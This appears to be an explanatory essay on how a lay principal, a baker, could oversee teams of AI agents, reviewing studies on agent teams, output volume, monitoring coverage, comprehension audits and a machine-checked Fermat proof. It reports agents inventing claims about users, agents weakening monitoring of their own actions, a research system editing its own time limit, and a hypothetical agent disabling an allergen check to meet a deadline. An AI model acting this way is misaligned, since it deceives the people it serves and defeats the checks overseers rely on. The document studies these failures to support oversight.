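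Agents don't always act on what they read. In the harder clinic scenarios, where the facts arrived over several calls, the responsible Opus 5 agent had every relevant fact in 57 percent of the cases where it failed to book the patient. Clearer instructions on handling urgent cases raised the team's overall success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, higher than the coordinator's.

The agents in the group orders also made things up about the people they served. An AI judge, whose accuracy the researchers didn't check against human judgments, found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58 percent of Opus 5 runs. The baker's agents should therefore quote her when they tell each other what she wants.

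### Having fewer agents

A coordinator beat the untreated teams in all four settings, so the baker might do better with one agent than with five. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) similarly recommends that companies fold many helper agents into one main agent, which loads the instructions and tools for each kind of work when it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design frequently produced better work than a set of specialised helpers, often faster and at a lower cost. One company had found that a dozen specialists made its customer service slow and inconsistent.

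Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), an independent test, supports the same conclusion. It had GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications, both alone and as leaders of teams. Each model worked at medium and maximum reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Score alone | Score with a team | Cost alone | Cost with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
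| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

Only the first gain is statistically significant, and Sol's score rose more when it reasoned for longer alone than when it was given a team. In the last row, the team costs $98 more per application. That is about a third of what the baker's accountant charges to review a tax return, and the accountant would probably do more for her than the team would.

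Other work also finds little benefit in larger teams. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two shared a job. In an experiment described in Engelland's *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (2026), accuracy peaked early as the group grew and then declined. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that replacing one agent with a team did not detectably change how often agents altered records wrongly, but failures to act became more common. Large teams can still help when the work is easy to divide and the result can be checked, as with the proof that a thousand agents produced together.

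A single agent would solve some of the baker's problems. It would see both the order for the gas oven and the insurance form, so no message could get lost between agents. She would also have only one set of questions to answer and one report to read.

But with a single agent, she would no longer have contradictions between agents, such as the mismatched headcounts, to alert her to errors. If that agent has the wrong number of employees, it will write the same number in the insurance form, the tax return and the food-safety plan. She loses less if her specialists run on the same model and read the same files, because they would have shared many mistakes anyway.

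A separate search can find a lot that the first one missed. When Anthropic looked for security flaws in open-source software, a cooperating group of 45 agents found 266, and a set of agents working independently found 21. The group missed 9 of those 21, despite its much larger effort. The independent agents were told to look in particular places, which suggests that a second agent is most useful when it approaches the work differently.

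An agent that does everything needs access to everything, including the payroll and the bank account. Anthropic's advice makes exceptions for checking, parallel work and jobs that need separate permissions. For the bakery, this might mean one agent that prepares all the documents, a second on a different model that checks them against the originals, and a third with a small spending limit that makes the payments. This arrangement is sensible, but none of these experiments compared it with five specialists and an orchestrator.

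### Nobody in charge

Almost none of these teams had a person overseeing them. Pappu and colleagues scored answers against a key, and the users in *Worse Together* were simulated. The experiments show how knowledge and doubts get lost inside a team, but not whether an overseer would have noticed the loss or brought out the missing facts by asking questions.

To check their AI grader, Shen and colleagues had crowdworkers with no training in ethics rate 74 of the consulting proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. These non-experts could tell the difference, at least on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

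The crowdworkers had a written guide, were looking for harm, and had nothing to gain from the plans. The baker would be reading a proposal to raise her own profits, with a summary that stresses the benefits. To get a review more like the crowdworkers', she could ask a friend with no stake in the bakery to read the plan and say who it would leave worse off.

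## Observation of agents at work

A friend can read one proposal carefully, but the baker's agents would send her new work every day. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents produce at a company that has rebuilt its work around them, and how long people would need to read it all.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

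By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees started themselves were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the researchers counted the time agents spent generating text and using tools, added the hours of any helper agents, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They calculated employees' hours by multiplying the number of staff by 40 hours a week. The average employee therefore had about 240 agent hours a week to keep track of.

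An agent that runs five helpers for an hour adds six hours to the total, even though the employee dealt with only one agent, so the total doesn't measure fan-out. It also counts hours of useless work the same as hours of good work.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person, or four minutes for every minute of work. At that ratio, the fan-out formula with waiting time gives a limit of 1.25 agents, because it treats waiting as a loss of performance. That makes sense for an aircraft that should have moved on, but an agent with a finished draft can sit idle overnight without harm. The 80 percent figure also doesn't show what the person was doing during the wait. She may have been in a meeting, or reading the draft closely, in which case the wait was part of her oversight.

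Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. It mostly doesn't for the baker, who should care more about which requests are waiting. Agents seem to be bad at telling people which requests are urgent. An Anthropic engineer compared them to someone who asks for help opening a juice box as urgently as someone with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an old finding in automation research that machines coordinate badly with people when they have no model of what those people are doing. The baker could require every request to include a deadline and the consequence of missing it, and have a program sort the requests so that "The policy lapses on Friday" comes before a question about the colour of a button.

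### More than anyone can read

To estimate reading time, the researchers took the number of tokens that agents produced, a token being a word or part of a word, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

reading hours = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60).

Hochstein gives the results for one person's agents over a week.

| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
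|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Non-technical staff as a whole would need about 20 hours, or half their work week, to read their 300,000 words. Engineers couldn't finish their reading even if they spent all 168 hours of the week on it.

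These figures overstate how much a person must read to oversee agents, since nobody needs to read everything an agent writes. But they understate the time needed to check the work, because a person can read an insurance clause in ten seconds and spend an hour finding out whether it is right. The baker's agents do work similar to that in the legal and finance rows. If they wrote as much as one finance employee's agents and she had eight hours a week for them, she could read less than a fifth of their output.

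Anthropic's employees responded by using more of their sessions with Claude for what the report calls meta-work, which is managing agents rather than doing the job itself. It includes planning for other agents, reviewing their work, building dashboards and writing down procedures. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of sessions, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure group. The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers used a program to classify chats from 2,000 one-line summaries, which contain little evidence of whether a chat was meta-work. Shares of sessions may also differ from shares of working time.

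Agents can do some of this meta-work. Hochstein mentions one agent that sorted other agents' requests and another that reviewed their output. The people using these agents are software experts, who can repair the system when it sorts badly. The baker could use the same arrangement, but if it ranked an urgent request too low, she would find out only after the deadline had passed.

People also talked to each other more. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of the rise came from the company's growth, but meetings also took up 16 percent more time for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

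The report's findings on quality are more reassuring. It compared code written by agents with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. The rate of deletions and reversals works as a test of quality here because other engineers use the code, and something breaks if it is bad. A wrong entry in the baker's tax return would stay there unless someone who knows tax looked at it, so she could learn very little from an absence of corrections.

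Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and it published totals and charts without the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The company also tripled in size within a year, which changes how people work even without AI. The study partly accounts for this by following the same engineers over time and comparing 192 who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and those who expected to benefit most may have started first.

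Evidence from other workplaces is thinner. Anthropic (2025) earlier surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who are even less like a lay principal than its finance staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. These companies are all customers, and most of what the interviewees describe needs an organisation, while the baker can reorganise only her own work.

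### Monitored actions and understood work

When people can't read everything, a company can have software watch the agents instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions. The other two measures it lists are the share of AI research that AI performs and the use of computing power. Anthropic reports its own figures and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check them.

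A figure for how many actions a company monitors needs a second figure beside it:

share of bad actions caught = share of actions monitored × chance that monitoring catches a bad one.

Suppose one company monitors 99 percent of its agents' actions and catches 60 percent of the bad ones it monitors, while another monitors 80 percent and catches 90 percent. If bad actions are equally common among monitored and unmonitored actions, the first company catches 59 percent of all bad actions and the second catches 72 percent. Anthropic's two-stage check on its coding agent, described earlier, misses 17 percent of dangerous actions even though it covers all of them. Such monitors also check for actions like deleting files or leaking passwords, so they wouldn't flag a tax agent that misreads a rule.

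*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing the people instead, by auditing whether they still understand work that AI systems have done for them. It concerns AI research, but a small version would suit the bakery. Every few months, the baker could put her files away and explain to a friend what her insurance excludes, when the landlord can end the lease, and roughly how much tax she expects to owe and why. The friend would compare her answers with the documents.

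If she can't answer, she has been approving things she doesn't understand, and she would learn this before a fire or a dispute with the landlord. Good answers would prove less, because she could clearly and accurately explain a deduction that the law doesn't allow. The audit would test whether she knows what she agreed to, which a lay person can do, but she would still need the accountant to say whether it was correct.

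### How experts oversee agents

Experienced software developers don't read everything either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 of them, 12 of whom used agents every day. They described four kinds of oversight: configuring an agent before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The paper concludes that developers aim for efficient oversight, not perfect oversight. For example, when code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

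Most of the 17 participants had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked for the same large company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical even of developers. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users with plenty of resources, and expect other people to have more trouble.

The baker can do some of this as well as a developer can. She needs no specialist knowledge to set an agent up with $3,000 and no power to cancel policies. When they plan together, she can supply her goals and the facts about her shop, though she should leave the method to the agent. Watching the agent work would help her only when the work involves something she knows about. She is worst off when she reviews the result, where a developer's shortcut of relying on tests would be most dangerous for her. A developer has some idea of what the tests leave out, but the baker may not know that a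 trial purchase doesn't show where the shop stores card numbers.

The laboratory that Passi and Singh observed had better conditions for oversight than most workplaces. Its biologists and computer scientists were testing agents, so checking the work was their main job. They turned ordinary laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot, into exercises they could repeat with different agents and new versions. They set the conditions in advance and examined the results and logs afterwards, without watching the agents continuously. On closer review, they found that some apparently completed tasks depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

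Passi and Singh argue that the way an agent works isn't automatically a method, by which they mean an agreed way of doing a task that others can repeat and challenge. An agent changes its approach as it meets errors and gaps, and the final result may not show these changes.

The repeatable exercise is worth copying. The baker could give her tax agent the records for a past year, without the return her accountant prepared, and compare the agent's figures with his. She can do this without knowing tax law, and she could repeat it in a few minutes after an update to the agent's model. The agent might still get the right figures in the wrong way, as happened with the fruit flies. To check for this, the accountant could change one fact, such as making the oven second-hand, and tell her what the new answer should be.

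The team of agents that worked on stellar spectra also had experts to answer its orchestrator's questions. Most of this evidence comes from experts, partly because they are the main users of agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API, so programmers are the easiest users to find and observe.

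### What happens when the user is a novice

The best observational evidence on people without expertise comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions between some 235,000 people and the company's coding agent. An AI model read each session and rated how much the person seemed to know about the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

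The rating applies to the task, not the person's profession. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she tells the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. By this standard, the baker is an expert when her web-shop agent builds an allergen filter and a novice when her tax agent calculates depreciation.

A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Trouble meant evidence of an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user.

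| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software. Most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, and deeper expertise added little. Knowing how to program mattered less than understanding the problem. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30 percent of their sessions, compared with 26 percent for everyone else, and managers did slightly better than software engineers in sessions that produced code.

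This suggests that spending an afternoon with the accountant to learn how write-offs work in general might help the baker more than any improvement to her agents' reports. In the debate experiments, people with the right general idea of a subject also did better on the narrow question. Neither result shows that a short lesson would be enough, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to receive one.

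The gap may also be smaller than it appears. Correcting the agent raises a person's expertise rating and probably makes the session go better, so the rating and the outcome are not fully separate. A novice may also succeed without leaving firm evidence, because she doesn't think to ask for a test.

A more serious weakness for the baker is that the measure of success counts a user's own confirmation as evidence, and a novice may confirm something that is wrong. If the baker thanked her tax agent for a mistaken return, the session could count as a verified success. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happened afterwards. The figures describe how often novices get stuck, but probably underestimate how often they leave satisfied with a bad result.

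Experts get more to read per instruction than novices do. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while one from a novice led to 5 actions and 600 words. At 250 words a minute, that is about 13 minutes of reading for the expert and between two and three for the novice. As people learn to direct agents well, they delegate larger pieces of work and get more output back.

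### A proof that nobody has to read

One person has overseen far more work than this without reading it. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in a 129-page paper in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check line by line. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one researcher and dozens of agents produced that version in 11 days.

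The agents generated about 6 billion tokens. By the formula that gave 43 hours for the finance department, reading them would take 300,000 hours, or more than 140 years of full-time work. The researcher could leave nearly all of them unread because Lean rejects a formal proof unless every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on how the agents found the steps.

Such a checker removes most of the difficulties in overseeing agents. Agents that share a mistaken belief can't outvote it, persuasive explanations don't affect it, and its accuracy doesn't drop after the first half hour. It finds errors itself, so oversight no longer depends on an opponent who may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. An agent can make thousands of failed attempts without harming the proof.

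The researcher's remaining job was mostly to direct the agents. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Moving them to Prove2Me, a platform built for such proofs, solved this. It kept a shared map of which statements depended on which others, so any agent could see what still needed proving.

In a second run, which Martin describes as a toy experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's steering. One agent led and 999 helped, using ordinary programming tools and a shared database. They used a third as many tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. The leader received 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

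Anthropic gave these agents the 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the usual proof, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The earlier work had settled how to divide the problem, which is a large part of the job of a person in charge.

A proof checker also can't tell whether the agents have proved the right thing. Suppose someone carelessly wrote that no a, b and c satisfy Fermat's equation for *every* n greater than 2 at once. This is easy to prove. Both a and b must be smaller than c, so if a³ + b³ = c³, then a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c × (a³ + b³), which equals c⁴, and the equation fails for n = 4. Lean would accept this valid proof, but it isn't a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Somebody has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with what people meant.

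A lay principal could do much of that comparison for this theorem with some help reading Lean, because the statement is about whole numbers and powers. She could then vouch for the result without understanding its proof. Many other theorems use terms that take years to learn, so she could not check their statements.

Hardly any of the bakery's work has a test like this. Mechanical tests exist in all five fields, but they check only a small part of what matters.

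| Field | A program can certify that | It can't certify that |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop | A trial purchase goes through | The shop handles card numbers safely in every case |
| Tax | The figures add up and match the invoices | The law allows the deduction |
| Insurance | The form and the payroll give the same number of staff | The policy would cover a fire in the duct |
| Lease and employment | The dates match the signed lease | A court would call the duct "structural" |
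| Food safety | The fridge stayed below its limit | The cleaning plan is good enough |

Writing the tax rules as a program would move some items from the right-hand column to the left. An expert would have to confirm that the program matches the law, just as somebody has to confirm that a formal statement matches the theorem. Unlike Fermat's equation, the tax rules can also change from year to year.

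A correct result also doesn't show that the agents behaved well, since an agent could damage Anthropic's systems to obtain a valid proof. In the second run, Anthropic kept each agent in a sealed-off environment without internet access, had a program check every command and file change before it took effect, and had a separate monitor review all the actions.

### Instructions taken as permission

OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 in which its agents did things nobody had approved. In some of them, an agent treated a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring of its own actions. Passi and Singh describe a similar case from 2024, when Sakana AI tested an automated research system and limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

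An agent may switch off a check without any hostile motive. Suppose the baker tells her web-shop agent to have the new cakes online by Monday, and an automatic check blocks the page because an allergen list is missing. If the agent can edit the check, it can meet the deadline by switching it off. She would never have agreed to that, but she didn't think to forbid it. She can add to her instructions that a deadline never overrides a check. It would be safer still if the agent had no access to the settings of any check on its own work.

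Some of the incidents became known only long afterwards. In one case, a government learned of an intrusion months after it happened. The baker can hardly expect to notice such things sooner than OpenAI, which has security staff and detailed records. The disclosures also can't show how common this behaviour is, because they include only incidents that somebody discovered.

She can prepare for finding a problem late by having a log that the agents can add to but not alter, and keeping it for at least as long as the tax authority can reopen a return. If she learned in October that an agent had switched off the allergen check in June, she could use the log to find which product pages had changed since then and compare them with her recipes herself.
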